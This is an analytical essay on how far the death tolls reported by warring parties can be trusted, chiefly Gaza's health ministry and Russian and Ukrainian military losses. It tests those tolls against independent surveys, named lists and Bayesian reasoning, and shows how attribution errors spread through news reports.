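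The first checks in the current war used staff deaths recorded by UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. In a letter to *The Lancet*, Huynh, Chin and Spiegel of Johns Hopkins University compared UNRWA's records with the ministry's figures up to 10 November 2023. UNRWA had lost 7.8 of every 1,000 employees, while the ministry's total implied 5.3 deaths per 1,000 people in Gaza. The two sets of figures also rose at similar times. If the ministry had been inventing deaths on a large scale, its rate should have been higher than the staff rate, unless staff faced unusual danger.

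The comparison is rough because UNRWA's employees are adults, while much of Gaza's population is children. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine improved it by limiting it to people aged 20 to 59. The ministry's death rate for that group was similar to the rates among UNRWA employees and health workers. The researchers also checked 7,028 deaths recorded up to 26 October and found one duplicate ID number and one implausible age. Neither team's results cover the months when the ministry's system was at its worst.

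### Pregnant women and the list of names

A later study, *Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict* (Jamaluddine, Jaffal and colleagues, 2026), covers those months. It followed 17,713 refugee women who were pregnant when the war began. Nurses in the West Bank phoned most of them and reached 10,928 of the women or their families. They learned that 67 of the women had died during pregnancy or within six weeks of its end.

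The researchers then searched the ministry's list of deaths up to 30 June 2024 for the women. They found 35 of the 67, and none of the women the nurses had reported alive. If a fifth of the names on the list had been false, the researchers would almost certainly have found some living women on it. They can't rule out a smaller error, because with only 35 matches there would be about a one in six chance of finding no living women even if 5 per cent of the names were false. Another 101 women on the list were among those the nurses couldn't reach or who refused to answer, so nobody could check them by phone.

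The 32 women missing from the list give a rough idea of how incomplete it was. It had 28,185 names at the time. If it missed the same share of everyone killed, the true number was about 54,000. But pregnant refugees may not be typical, and some of the 67 probably died of medical complications rather than violence.

### How many deaths the ministry missed

Zeina Jamaluddine had already led a capture-recapture study of the whole population, published in *The Lancet* in January 2025. Her team compared the ministry's hospital list, the deaths reported through its online form, and obituaries on social media. It estimated 64,260 deaths from injury up to 30 June 2024, with a 95 per cent interval from 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry's total for the same period was about 41 per cent lower.

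The estimate is only partly independent, because two of the three lists came from the ministry, and false names on those lists could distort the result. The lists also affect each other. If a hospital has already identified someone, the family has little reason to fill in the form, which makes the estimate too high unless the model corrects for it. Across all the plausible models, the intervals ran from 47,457 to 88,332. Even the bottom of that range is well above the roughly 38,000 deaths the ministry had reported.

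*Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Gaza Mortality Survey, a household survey that didn't rely on the ministry's lists. The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research carried it out between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Spagat criticised the 2006 Lancet survey of Iraq, so it's hard to accuse him of favouring large numbers.

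Ten teams of two interviewed 2,000 households, ten in each of 200 clusters. They first asked who had lived in the household on 6 October 2023, then what had happened to each person. This order makes respondents less likely to include the deaths of relatives who lived elsewhere, as respondents to the ORB poll in Iraq probably did. The average household had 4.9 people, compared with 5.5 in the population, which also suggests that respondents did not add relatives from elsewhere. Of the 2,058 households approached, 58 refused to take part.

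Of the 9,729 people in these households, 393 had died violently. The researchers weighted the answers so that the sample matched Gaza's pre-war population in age, sex, home area and household size. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025, with an interval from 63,600 to 86,800, or 3.4 per cent of the population. They give the ministry's figure for the same period as 49,090, which is 34.7 per cent lower than their estimate. Their estimate is 53 per cent higher than the ministry's figure, and a chatbot could easily mix up the two percentages.

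The ministry's total at the end of 2024 was 45,541, according to UN figures in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Cyprus Mail mistakenly describes the 49,000 as what health officials had announced "at the time". The 49,090 presumably includes deaths that the ministry confirmed later. Someone relying on the ministry in January 2025 therefore saw a figure about 39 per cent below the survey's.

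| Source | Deaths up to | Violent deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry, published at the time | 31 December 2024 | 45,541 | none |
| Ministry, as compared with the survey | 5 January 2025 | 49,090 | none |
| Capture-recapture | 30 June 2024 | 64,260 | 55,298–78,525 |
| Gaza Mortality Survey | 5 January 2025 | 75,200 | 63,600–86,800 |
| The same survey without one team | 5 January 2025 | 64,100 | 54,100–74,100 |
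| The same survey without weighting | 5 January 2025 | 85,200 | 71,800–98,600 |
| Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues | 31 December 2024 | 78,318 | 70,614–87,504 |

The last estimate adds less than it seems to. Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues call its agreement with the survey "robust mutual validation", but they obtained it by dividing the ministry's count by the share of deaths it was thought to record, and they took that share from the capture-recapture study. With 41 per cent of deaths missing, the basic calculation is:

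45,541 / 0.59 ≈ 77,200

The model also varies the share by age and sex, and its estimate includes about 1,000 Hamas fighters killed in Israel on 7 October. The estimate is mostly the capture-recapture result extended by six months, so it shouldn't count as a third confirmation.

The survey's interviewers could not enter North Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, where 449,000 to 494,000 people remained, about a fifth of the pre-war population, so they interviewed people displaced from those areas instead. If those who stayed died at a higher rate than those who left, the estimate would rise by 7 to 27 per cent in the scenarios that Spagat and colleagues considered plausible. The estimate could also be too high, since some families may have fled because a strike had already killed one of them. The survey also missed households with no survivors, and it counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

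One of the ten teams recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths. Without its interviews, the estimate falls to 64,100. The researchers found that the team had worked in five heavily attacked areas and in three shelters that gave priority to families with casualties. They found no discrepancies between its supervised and unsupervised interviews. Fabrication therefore looks unlikely, but the sample may still have included too many of these shelters by chance. However, leaving out the team that recorded the most deaths will always lower an estimate, even if every team worked perfectly. The estimate of 64,100 is a useful cautious figure, and its whole interval is still above the ministry's 49,090.

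The survey used some information from the authorities in Gaza. To find out where displaced people were living, the polling centre consulted municipal and social assistance offices, along with UN agencies, charities and satellite images. Bad information could have skewed the choice of places to visit, but families reported the deaths themselves. The data and code are public.

Together, the two methods suggest that by early 2025 the ministry had counted roughly six to eight of every ten violent deaths. Scaling up today's count of 74,812 on that basis would count some deaths twice, because the ministry has since added thousands that it had missed.

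Spagat and colleagues estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths from their survey. They subtracted the 7,716 expected in peacetime, which left about 8,540 excess deaths, with an interval from 4,540 to 12,500. A 2024 letter to *The Lancet* had suggested that indirect deaths could be four times as numerous as violent ones, which would mean about 300,000 indirect deaths given the survey's estimate of 75,200 violent ones. In an October 2024 letter, doctors who had worked in Gaza claimed that 62,413 people had died of starvation. The survey rules out both figures for the first 15 months. It can't rule out many indirect deaths after that, and conditions worsened in 2025.

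### The critics' case

In March 2024, the statistician Abraham Wyner argued in *Tablet* magazine that the ministry's daily totals from 26 October to 10 November 2023 were too regular to be real. The cumulative total rose by about 270 deaths a day, plus or minus 15 per cent, and its graph was almost a straight line. Because air strikes hit homes, Wyner also expected more children to die on days when more women died, but the daily figures showed almost no such correlation.

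The straight line is weak evidence, because running totals nearly always look straight. If deaths alternated between 100 and 400 a day for two weeks, a straight line would still explain 99 per cent of the variation in the running total. The narrow daily range is a better argument, because one bomb can kill dozens of people, so daily deaths should vary a lot. But the ministry's figures show how many deaths it processed each day, and overwhelmed hospitals may process bodies at a steadier rate than people are killed. Delays in identifying the dead could also hide the link between women's and children's deaths.

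These explanations are plausible but unproven, so Wyner's objection to using the early daily figures still stands. But his conclusion that the ministry invented its numbers does not fit the evidence that followed. The ministry later published tens of thousands of names, and the capture-recapture study and the survey both found more deaths than it had counted.

Andrew Fox's *Questionable Counting* (2024), written for the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, examined individual entries in the ministry's lists. Fox reported men listed as women, adults listed as children, and people who had died of natural causes or before the war. He argued that the ministry had inflated both the total and the share of women and children.

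The lists had errors, as the faulty ID numbers and the removals in 2025 show, but these would change the picture only if there were enough of them, all in one direction. In the survey, women, children and people over 64 made up 56.2 per cent of violent deaths, with an interval from 50.4 to 61.9, compared with 54.0 per cent in the ministry's figures. If Fox were right about a systematic distortion, the ministry's share should be clearly higher than the survey's, but it is slightly lower.

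**Natural deaths.** Aizenberg (2026), in *Everything You Need to Know About Gaza's Fatality Numbers*, also argues that the ministry doesn't properly account for natural deaths. At worst, if the ministry's 49,090 deaths included all 7,716 natural deaths expected in the survey period, about 41,400 would be violent, an error of 16 per cent. But the survey's interviewers asked about violent and non-violent deaths separately and still found far more violent deaths than the ministry had. So natural deaths may have inflated the list, but by less than the number of violent deaths it missed. Nobody outside the ministry seems to have measured how many natural deaths remain on the list.

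Aizenberg accepts that in earlier wars "the overall fatality total fell within a plausible range". In the article, Aizenberg mainly objects to how Hamas presents the dead, especially its own fighters.

**Women and children.** Critics rightly dispute the widely repeated claim by officials in Gaza that about 70 per cent of the dead were women and children. In June 2024, the Associated Press reported that the ministry's records showed this share falling while its public statements still described women and children as the majority. Women and girls made up an unusually high share of deaths at the start of the war. According to Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues, they were about 40 per cent of the ministry's first list, and later lists had a larger share of men.

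Anadolu's *İsrail'in Gazze'deki soykırımında 3 yılda yaklaşık 22 bin çocuk hayatını kaybetti* reports the ministry's October 2026 breakdown of 74,237 deaths: 21,976 children, 11,301 women, 5,405 older people and 35,555 men. Women and children are 45 per cent of the dead, or 52 per cent if older people of both sexes are included. The ministry's own data therefore show that the 70 per cent claim is wrong for the war as a whole.

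Even correct breakdowns can mislead if they leave out unidentified people. In October 2025, OCHA reported a total of 67,173 deaths, but the accompanying breakdown added up to 60,199. The 18,430 children in the breakdown were 31 per cent of the people it covered. Dividing them by the total gives 27 per cent, which is not a proper share because the total includes unidentified people. In July 2026, OCHA's *Reported impact snapshot* (2026) still noted that its breakdowns covered only people identified by the end of 2025.

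In October 2026, the Australia/Israel & Jewish Affairs Council (AIJAC), an advocacy group, used the ministry's 2025 annual report to challenge claims about both famine and civilian deaths. The American Israelite's *New analysis challenges Gaza famine, casualty claims using Hamas-run ministry data* reports 50,227 births and 24,650 deaths in Gaza in 2025, a natural population increase of about 1.2 per cent. It lists only 5,780 of the deaths as non-violent and 73.4 per cent of the dead as male.

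The share of males among the dead doesn't show the share of women and children, because boys are both male and children. That share also includes people who died of illness. The ministry's age and sex breakdown is better evidence, and it refutes the 70 per cent claim without AIJAC's argument. Population growth doesn't show that few people were killed either, because a population with this many births can keep growing even if attacks kill 17,000 people in a year.

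The ministry probably failed to record many non-violent deaths in 2025. It counted 5,780, slightly fewer than the 6,043 the US Census Bureau had projected for that year without a war. Taken at face value, that would mean hunger and the collapse of health care caused no excess deaths. But the survey's 16,300 non-violent deaths in 15 months are equivalent to about 13,000 a year, and it's hard to believe that such deaths fell by more than half in a year when UN-backed experts declared a famine in Gaza City. The ministry may also have recorded some non-violent deaths as war deaths, as Aizenberg's argument would suggest. Either way, its count is incomplete and can't show how many people died of hunger. A total for all of Gaza over a whole year is also a poor test of a famine declared in one city in August.

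Israel's Foreign Ministry promoted the analysis while calling Hamas's figures "not a reliable source". It's fair to argue from an opponent's numbers, but anyone who accepts the report as evidence against famine should also accept the roughly 17,300 deaths it attributes to Israeli attacks, or explain why only one of the figures is reliable.

### Incidents, fighters and later deaths

The tests support the ministry's total as a minimum and its breakdown by age and sex as roughly right, but they don't show that its toll for any particular strike is correct. A survey of 2,000 households can't check the toll of one explosion, and its interviewers did not ask where people had died. An error of several hundred deaths in one incident, such as the disputed toll at al-Ahli hospital, would be too small to affect the comparison of totals.

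The ministry's lists don't record which of the dead were fighters, and the survey doesn't estimate how many were. Women, children and older people made up 56.2 per cent of the dead, but this is not the civilian share, because many of the men were civilians and some of the teenagers may have been fighters. The survey's definition of a violent death covers anyone killed in or because of the fighting, regardless of who killed them, so Aizenberg's complaint that the toll includes people killed by Hamas remains untested.

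The tests also end in early January 2025. Since then, the ministry has added about 29,000 deaths to its published total, including some that occurred before that date, and no independent survey has covered the later part of the war. A model can cite the survey as evidence that the ministry was undercounting violent deaths 15 months into the war, but not as proof that today's total is too low by the same amount.

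## When a source with a stake in the war can be believed

Gaza's health ministry answers to a warring party, yet its total turned out to be too low. Russia's defence ministry also answers to a warring party, and in September 2022 it admitted that 5,937 of its soldiers had died, when the true number was probably several times higher. A model that treats the two ministries alike will either mislead people about Russian deaths or discard the best running count for Gaza.

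### Interest, bias and reliability

An interested source gains or loses depending on what the number turns out to be. A biased source errs mostly in one direction, intentionally or not. An unreliable source makes errors so large or irregular that its figures are little help in finding the true number. A source can be any one of these without being the others, although people often treat them as a single defect.

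The Uppsala Conflict Data Program takes no side in the wars it records, and its staff have no motive to hide deaths, but its counts are biased downward because the staff choose cautious figures when in doubt. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024), in *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars*, asked those staff how many deaths probably lay behind the numbers they had entered. Their answers, which are expert judgments rather than measurements, implied about two real deaths for an event with one reported death, and about 130 for an event with 100. They suspected slight over-reporting only for events above 23,000 deaths.

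Sources can also be wrong without having a motive to mislead. Vesco and colleagues write that Russia under-reports its military deaths by 30 per cent, but the study they cite found that Russia reported only 30 per cent of them, a shortfall of 70 per cent. The least reliable death tolls for Iraq came from university researchers and a polling firm, not from an army.

A biased source can still be useful. If a ministry always reports half of all deaths, anyone who knows this can double its figures, and even someone who doesn't can tell from them whether the killing is getting worse. But the bias may change without warning, which would make both inferences unreliable.

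### The case for ignoring warring parties

People who dismiss a warring party's figure usually rely on an argument like this:

1. The source belongs to a party to the war.
2. That party gains if people believe a false figure.
3. A source that gains from a false figure will publish one.
4. A false figure is no evidence of the true one.
5. So everyone should disregard the source's figure.

Sources for wartime death tolls often have a stake in the war, but that alone is not enough to judge their figures. Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency, is as much a part of a warring state as the defence ministry is. Its internal death records are still the best evidence of how many Russian soldiers have died, because officials kept them to run the country and did not intend to publish them.

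Whether a party gains from a false figure depends on whose deaths it is counting. Mediazona's *At least 47,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine* (2023) warns that each side in a war tends to exaggerate the enemy's losses and play down its own. The same ministry can therefore have a motive to overstate one figure in a table and understate another.

A government that wants to lie about deaths must also be able to keep up the lie, and some lies are much harder to keep up than others. It can hide deaths by ceasing to publish data, as Russia's statistics agency, Rosstat, did with mortality data in mid-2025. But to invent 20,000 deaths and publish them with names and ID numbers, it needs real people who won't turn up alive, or fake people whom no one can disprove through relatives or official registers. When a source publishes names, readers should therefore worry more that it has hidden deaths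 than that it has invented them.

The fourth premise is false whenever the direction of the bias is clear. Russia's government had strong reason to keep its figure low, so its count of 5,937 soldiers killed by September 2022 is a reliable minimum, though a poor estimate of the actual total.

Even if all four premises were true, anyone who used the conclusion would have to reject Ukrainian and Russian claims about each other's losses, Hamas's figures for Gaza, and Israel's figures for Hamas fighters killed. Critics who apply it to only one side in a war are relying on some other reason, and should state it.

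### What makes testimony credible

David Hume thought that being told something is a reason to believe it only if experience shows that speakers of that sort tend to be right. Thomas Reid thought that people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it. Both views require evidence about the source of a disputed death toll, because the dispute is itself a reason for doubt.

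Most people start with the source's motive. From that they can infer which way an error would probably go, but not whether there is an error or how large it is.

Whether outsiders can check a death toll matters more than whether its source has a stake in the war. Publishing a list of names gives critics a way to expose false entries, so a source that knows this and publishes anyway probably expects the list to hold up. Because the Gaza ministry's list included names, researchers could check whether any of the women on it were still alive, which they couldn't have done with a round number announced at a press conference. Publishing names is weaker evidence of honesty if the source doesn't care about being caught, but outsiders can still check the names.

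A source's past accuracy is good evidence about its future claims if they are of the same kind and made in the same way under similar conditions. Most mistakes about track records come from applying them to claims that don't meet these conditions.

A statement against interest is one that would hurt the speaker if people believed it. In August 2022, Israel blamed misfired Palestinian rockets for three strikes that had killed children in Gaza, but it later accepted responsibility for one of them. That admission is more convincing than the original denials. But only part of a statement may go against the speaker's interest. Russia announced 5,937 deaths as it called up 300,000 reservists, when it probably had to admit some losses and a low number was useful. It was against Russia's interest to admit that thousands had died, but not to imply that the total was no higher.

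### Why three checks may be worth one

Bayes' rule shows how much agreement with later checks should raise confidence in a source. It works with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the source is accurate ÷ chance of the evidence if it inflates)

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a ministry is accurate or that it inflates its figures, so the odds are 1 to 1. A later check has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing with an accurate ministry and a 20 per cent chance of agreeing with one that inflates. Agreement is then four times likelier if the ministry is accurate. If three independent checks all agree:

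1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64

The odds are now 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. A check that disagreed would divide the odds by four, cancelling one success.

Now suppose that all three teams took their names from the ministry's own lists. If the ministry had invented people, all three would have counted them. Once one team has agreed with the ministry, the other two would agree whether or not the names were real, so they multiply the odds by 1:

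1 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4

Even 4 to 1 may be too high. A check that relies on the ministry's lists might agree with the ministry's total 80 per cent of the time if the ministry is accurate and 60 per cent if it inflates. Agreement would then raise even odds that the ministry is accurate to only about 1.3 to 1. If a UN agency republishes the total without examining it, the odds don't change.

Distrust of warring parties belongs in the starting odds:

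| Odds before any check (accurate to inflated) | After three independent checks | After three checks worth one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 64 to 1 (98%) | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| 1 to 10 | 6.4 to 1 (86%) | 0.4 to 1 (29%) |
| 1 to 100 | 0.64 to 1 (39%) | 0.04 to 1 (4%) |

A suspicious reader and a trusting one can therefore reasonably disagree for a while, but enough independent checks will lead them to agree. Only a reader who starts out certain that the ministry lies can ignore every check.

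The example leaves out a third possibility, that the ministry undercounts. In Gaza, the household survey found many more deaths than the ministry reported. This is strong evidence that the ministry didn't inflate its total, but not that the total was right.

### From a war's total to one explosion

On 17 October 2023, an explosion killed people sheltering in the courtyard of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. News outlets at first reported more than 500 deaths, apparently because of a mistranslated statement about 500 victims, a figure that included the injured. The health ministry then put the number killed at 471. US intelligence put it at 100 to 300, and the Anglican diocese that runs the hospital put it at 200. Human Rights Watch questioned the ministry's figure. No independent investigator has verified any of these numbers.

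The ministry's record on totals for earlier wars is weak evidence about its figure of 471 deaths at al-Ahli. Those totals had been within a few per cent of the UN's, which some people took as a reason to accept 471. But staff had weeks or months to compile them and could correct them as families identified the dead, whereas the 471 was an early figure for a single incident. An error in that figure would not discredit the total for the war, either.

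The American range needs the same scrutiny. The United States is Israel's ally and had already blamed a misfired Palestinian rocket for the explosion. It published a range instead of names, so outsiders can't check its work. The range is at least wide enough to show that American analysts didn't know the number, and the diocese's figure falls in the middle of it.

Motive is especially hard to use in judging the al-Ahli death toll, because investigators still disagree about whose weapon caused the explosion. A high toll helps Hamas if people believe Israel was responsible, but hurts the Palestinian side if they believe a Palestinian rocket was. A model asked about al-Ahli should give the range of estimates, from 100 to 471, and say that the number is unverified. It should not choose the ministry's figure just because the ministry has been right about other things.

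### From one's own dead to the enemy's

Armies know much more about their own dead than about the enemy's, and they have a motive to understate the first and overstate the second. In *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, Radford, Dai and colleagues (2023) tried to measure these biases for the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They collected 4,609 reports of losses and fitted a statistical model that estimates both the true losses and how much each group of sources tends to overstate or understate them.

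Russian sources reported 0.3 deaths for every Russian soldier killed (interval 0.1 to 0.5) and 4.3 for every Ukrainian soldier killed. Ukrainian sources reported nearly two Russian deaths for each real one, but the interval was 1.0 to 3.4, which just includes accurate reporting. The researchers found no sign of bias in Ukrainian sources' reports of Ukraine's own dead.

The model inferred the real losses only from the reports themselves, 84 per cent of which came from Ukrainian sources. Official Russian mortality data offer a partial check. *War fatalities in Russia in 2022–2023 estimated via excess male mortality* compares male and female deaths and finds 20,600 excess male deaths in 2022, a figure it treats as a lower bound. Ukraine's defence ministry was already claiming 55,510 Russian dead in September of that year, so Ukraine may have exaggerated more than the model suggests. The finding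 that Ukraine reported its own dead without bias rests on only 67 reports of Ukrainian military deaths.

In November 2026 two hacker groups, the Belarusian Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow, gave journalists Rosstat's records of deaths since 2021. The files had nearly 45 million entries, but most deaths appeared several times because officials had updated the records. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026), a joint investigation with Meduza, another independent Russian outlet, reduced the entries to about 11.7 million deaths. At least 490,000 of the dead were soldiers killed in the war whose deaths officials had registered by late September 2026. The hackers, using records that ended in August, estimated 394,000 to 450,000.

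Hackers who oppose the Russian government could have altered the files. The journalists compared the files with Russia's register of inheritance cases, other leaked registries, court rulings, Rosstat's published statistics and their own list of names. Some of these checks overlap, since an inheritance case normally starts from a registered death. The list of names is more independent. According to Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026), volunteers build it from relatives' posts, local news and regional officials' statements, and it had reached 286,000 names by early November. Mediazona has a stake too, because the leak supported its earlier estimates, but the hackers also gave the records to rival outlets, which can check its analysis.

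Mediazona estimates that about 700,000 Russian soldiers had died by September, after adjusting for slow registration and missing soldiers. This adjustment is less certain than the count of registered deaths, which is a firm minimum. Mediazona has documented more than 160,000 reports of missing soldiers since 2023, and fewer than 10 per cent of those soldiers were later confirmed alive (Farrell, 2026, *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000, media reports*). Most of the rest are probably dead, but a few may be prisoners or deserters.

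*Зеленский* (2026), from Центр журналистских расследований, reports that on 31 July 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, put Russian military deaths at about 700,000 and Ukrainian ones at about 50,000. His figure for Russian deaths was roughly right. A NATO official estimated that 28,000 Russian soldiers died in September. At that rate, Mediazona's estimate for the end of July would have been about 645,000, and Zelensky's was 9 per cent higher. Hyatt's *Half a million Russian troops killed since start of full-scale invasion* (2026) reports that British intelligence put the total at only half a million in September. Britain supports Ukraine and had no obvious reason to understate Russian losses, but its figure was barely above the number of deaths Russia had registered.

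Zelensky's figure for Ukraine's own dead was much less credible. Радіо Свобода's *Зеленський стверджує, що сили РФ втратили вбитими приблизно 700 тисяч осіб* compares his claims with those of UALosses, a project that lists Ukrainian dead by name. UALosses had nearly 100,000 names and almost as many missing. In February, the BBC had estimated 200,000 Ukrainian military deaths. Zelensky's figure was also lower than the 55,000 that Ukraine had announced that month, and a running total of deaths shouldn't fall.

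| Soldiers killed | According to their own government | According to the enemy | Collected names | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 5,937 (September 2022) | 700,000 (July 2026) | 286,000 (November 2026) | 700,000 (September 2026) |
| Ukrainian | 50,000 (July 2026) | 1.5 million, including wounded (February 2026) | 106,000 (October 2026) | 200,000 (February 2026) |

The Russian and Ukrainian governments both understate their own military deaths, Russia by much more. A model should treat each government's figure for its own soldiers as a minimum, and replace it with the count of collected names once that count is higher. Claims about the enemy are harder to correct. In 2022, a reader could reasonably have halved Ukraine's claims about Russian deaths, but halving Zelensky's later figure of 700,000 would give 350,000, far below the number of deaths in Russia's own registry.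 A correction based on one year of a war can fail in a later year, even for the same government's claims about the same enemy.

### From one war to the next

For years after the war in Bosnia ended in 1995, the Bosnian government and news outlets around the world said it had killed 200,000 people. Mirsad Tokača, a Bosniak who had fought in the war, then set out to collect the names of the dead and missing. His team spent years visiting some 400 cemeteries, copying every wartime newspaper and talking to families. It counted 97,207 people, according to IWPR's *Bosnia's Book of the Dead*.

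Tokača's total was about half the figure his own side preferred, and RFE/RL's *Bosnian Researcher Counts War Dead, And Faces Threats For His Methods* reports that most of the criticism came from fellow Bosniaks. He is therefore unlikely to have skewed the total to please them. In his database, 66 per cent of the dead, and more than 80 per cent of the civilians among them, were Bosniaks, so the lower total did not change which group had suffered most.

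Tokača argued that with a list of names "there will be no more games about numbers". One critic, Smail Cekic, accused him of obscuring the scale of the genocide and wanted to count the children the dead would have had, which would measure something other than deaths. A better objection came from Izvor, an association in Prijedor that keeps its own list of people killed or missing there. It found living people in the database, including a man who ran a bakery. The list was imperfect, but because it gave names, others could find its errors, which they could not have done with a round figure of 200,000.

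Bosnia's wartime figure of 200,000 deaths was about double the actual toll, but in Gaza, a named list and a household survey showed that the wartime count was too low. Bosnia's figure was an estimate without names, whereas Gaza's total comes mostly from individual records. Vesco and colleagues cite published estimates for Bosnia that run from 25,000 to 329,000, which suggests that little evidence constrained such figures before anyone collected names. Bosnia is a good reason to distrust an unsourced round number in another war, whichever side it favours, but not to distrust a list of names.

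### Governments that deny deaths

A denial is also a claim by an interested source and needs the same tests. In June 2025 Russia's ambassador in London, Andrei Kelin, denied that Russian casualties had reached a million but refused to give the real number. The denial may well have been true, since a US think tank put the dead and wounded at just over 950,000 that month, but it did not help establish how many soldiers had died.

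A government that denies deaths can often prevent others from checking. In 2022, a Russian court ruled that a published list of dead soldiers was classified information. Ukraine also keeps its military losses secret and restricts the population data that researchers could use to estimate them. If a government reports no deaths from a strike and keeps investigators away, its denial provides little evidence, because it might have done the same if fifty people had died. If it lets investigators in and they find no bodies, the denial deserves far more weight.

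The same goes for a denial of responsibility. Israel's admission about the strike in August 2022 shows that an official denial alone cannot settle who was responsible. It does not show that Israel's other denials were false, just as one inflated figure from Hamas would not show that every Palestinian figure is inflated.

### NGOs and UN agencies

Charities and UN agencies have interests in a war even when they aren't fighting in it. A charity may raise more money when a war looks deadlier. A UN agency may record killings by governments whose permission it needs to work, which gives it a reason to be cautious. Both also have reputations to protect, which usually encourages accuracy but can make them reluctant to withdraw a number they have defended for years.

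There is better evidence that these organisations' records are biased by where they work than by their aims. Their records from loyalist parts of Syria and Russian-occupied Ukraine, for example, are thin. News coverage also has gaps. A study cited by Vesco and colleagues found that the international press reported only 28.5 per cent of deadly insurgent attacks in Afghanistan in 2008.

Local loyalties can also bias reporting. When Christians and Muslims fought in the Indonesian city of Ambon, newspapers from each community were more inclined to blame the other. During Libya's 2011 uprising, media in non-democracies tended to ignore government atrocities and over-report those by rebels, while media in democracies did the reverse. A chatbot that treats five outlets in allied countries as independent sources will repeat their shared bias with more confidence than any one of them deserves.

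A UN label should raise a model's confidence in a death toll only as much as the UN's own work justifies. UN monitors in Ukraine interview survivors and examine bodies, so their work is a check on what officials announce. When a UN office passes on a ministry's total, it adds no independent evidence.

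## Attribution: saying whose figure it is

Anyone who writes "according to Gaza's government media office, more than 14,500 children have died" asserts only that the media office gave this number. That is true even though the number was probably wrong. Attribution lets readers judge a source and look it up, but it doesn't replace checking the figure. A model can attribute every figure correctly and still give a user a false idea of how many people have died.

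The verb matters too. "Said" commits the writer to very little. "Claimed" suggests doubt, while "acknowledged" and "admitted" treat the figure as true, so a writer who reports that an army "acknowledged" 70,000 deaths is also presenting that figure as correct. "According to" is usually neutral, but some people hear doubt in it. *Media Coverage of War Victims* gives "according to the Hamas-controlled health ministry" as an example of wording that undermines a source, so some of the doubt it found in news articles may have been ordinary attribution.

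### Who counted and who repeated

The producer of a figure is whoever gathered the evidence and arrived at the number. Other bodies may relay, endorse or dispute the figure without counting any deaths themselves.

An organisation may produce its own figures in one war and relay someone else's in another. At the UN's *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* on 13 May 2024, the spokesman Farhan Haq reported more than 700 civilian casualties in Ukraine that April, which the UN's own monitors had documented. For new deaths around Kharkiv he cited local authorities. For Gaza he cited the health ministry, because UN staff there could not verify its figures. "The UN says" would be a fair summary only of the April figure. Haq added that the ministry had been "generally accurate" in the past, but that remark does not endorse the figure it gave that week.

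Politicians also switch between doubting a source's figures and using them. In October 2023, President Biden said he had "no confidence" in the Gaza health ministry's figures. The following March, when the ministry's total had just passed 30,000, he said there could not be "another 30,000 Palestinians dead", as WYSO's *Why the U.N. revised the numbers of women and children killed* (2024) recounts.

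News reports can drop the original source of a figure within days. On 14 March 2024, an OCHA infographic credited Gaza's government media office with the figure of more than 13,000 children killed, according to Sight Magazine (2024). UNICEF, the UN children's agency, gave the same figure in a press statement but credited the health ministry. UNICEF's director, Catherine Russell, then repeated it on American television without naming a source. Reuters reported the interview, and one version, *More than 13,000 children killed in Gaza in Israel offensive* (Singh, 2024), names only UNICEF as the source. A fuller version, FBC News' *UNICEF says over 13,000 children killed in Gaza in Israel's offensive* (2024), adds that a UNICEF spokesperson, asked where the number came from, pointed to the press statement. Someone who read only the first version could reasonably have thought that UNICEF had counted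 the deaths itself.

A model that finds "UNICEF says" in a headline should look for the producer and name it first:

> Gaza's government media office said in March 2024 that the war had killed more than 13,000 children. UN agencies repeated the figure but had not verified it.

People who pass on a figure can also introduce errors. The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026) reports that the capture-recapture study in *The Lancet* put Gaza's true toll around 40 per cent above the official one. The study's estimate was about 70 per cent above the official count. The article's figure is a confusion with the count's shortfall, which was about 41 per cent of the estimate. The same article reports a UN special rapporteur's remark that some scholars think the toll could reach 680,000. If a chatbot shortened that to "the UN says up to 680,000", it would present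 unnamed scholars' speculation as a UN estimate.

### How the UN appeared to halve a toll

During the war, OCHA regularly published *Hostilities in the Gaza Strip and Israel* (2024), a one-page summary of reported deaths and damage. Between the 3 May and 8 May 2024 editions, the number of children reported killed fell from more than 14,500 to 7,797.

| | 3 May 2024 | 8 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All reported deaths (health ministry) | 34,622 | 34,844 |
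| Who produced the breakdown | Government media office | Health ministry |
| Deaths the breakdown covers | All reported deaths | 24,686 identified by 30 April |
| Children | More than 14,500 | 7,797 |
| Women | More than 9,500 | 4,959 |
| Men | Not given | 10,006 |
| Older people | Not given | 1,924 |

OCHA had replaced the media office's breakdown, which covered all reported deaths, with the ministry's, which covered only those of people the ministry had fully identified. About 10,000 unidentified people were still in the total but no longer in the breakdown.

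Many news outlets compared the two sets of numbers as if they covered the same deaths. The *Jerusalem Post* said that the UN "seemingly halves" its estimate, and Fox News reported almost 50 per cent fewer women and children killed, according to Mediaite's *‘Not Quite the Case. No’*. Ynet, an Israeli news site, presented 24,686 as the UN's total and contrasted it with "Hamas figures" of 35,091, although both numbers came from the health ministry. Israel's foreign minister called for the UN secretary-general to resign (Langrand, 2024).

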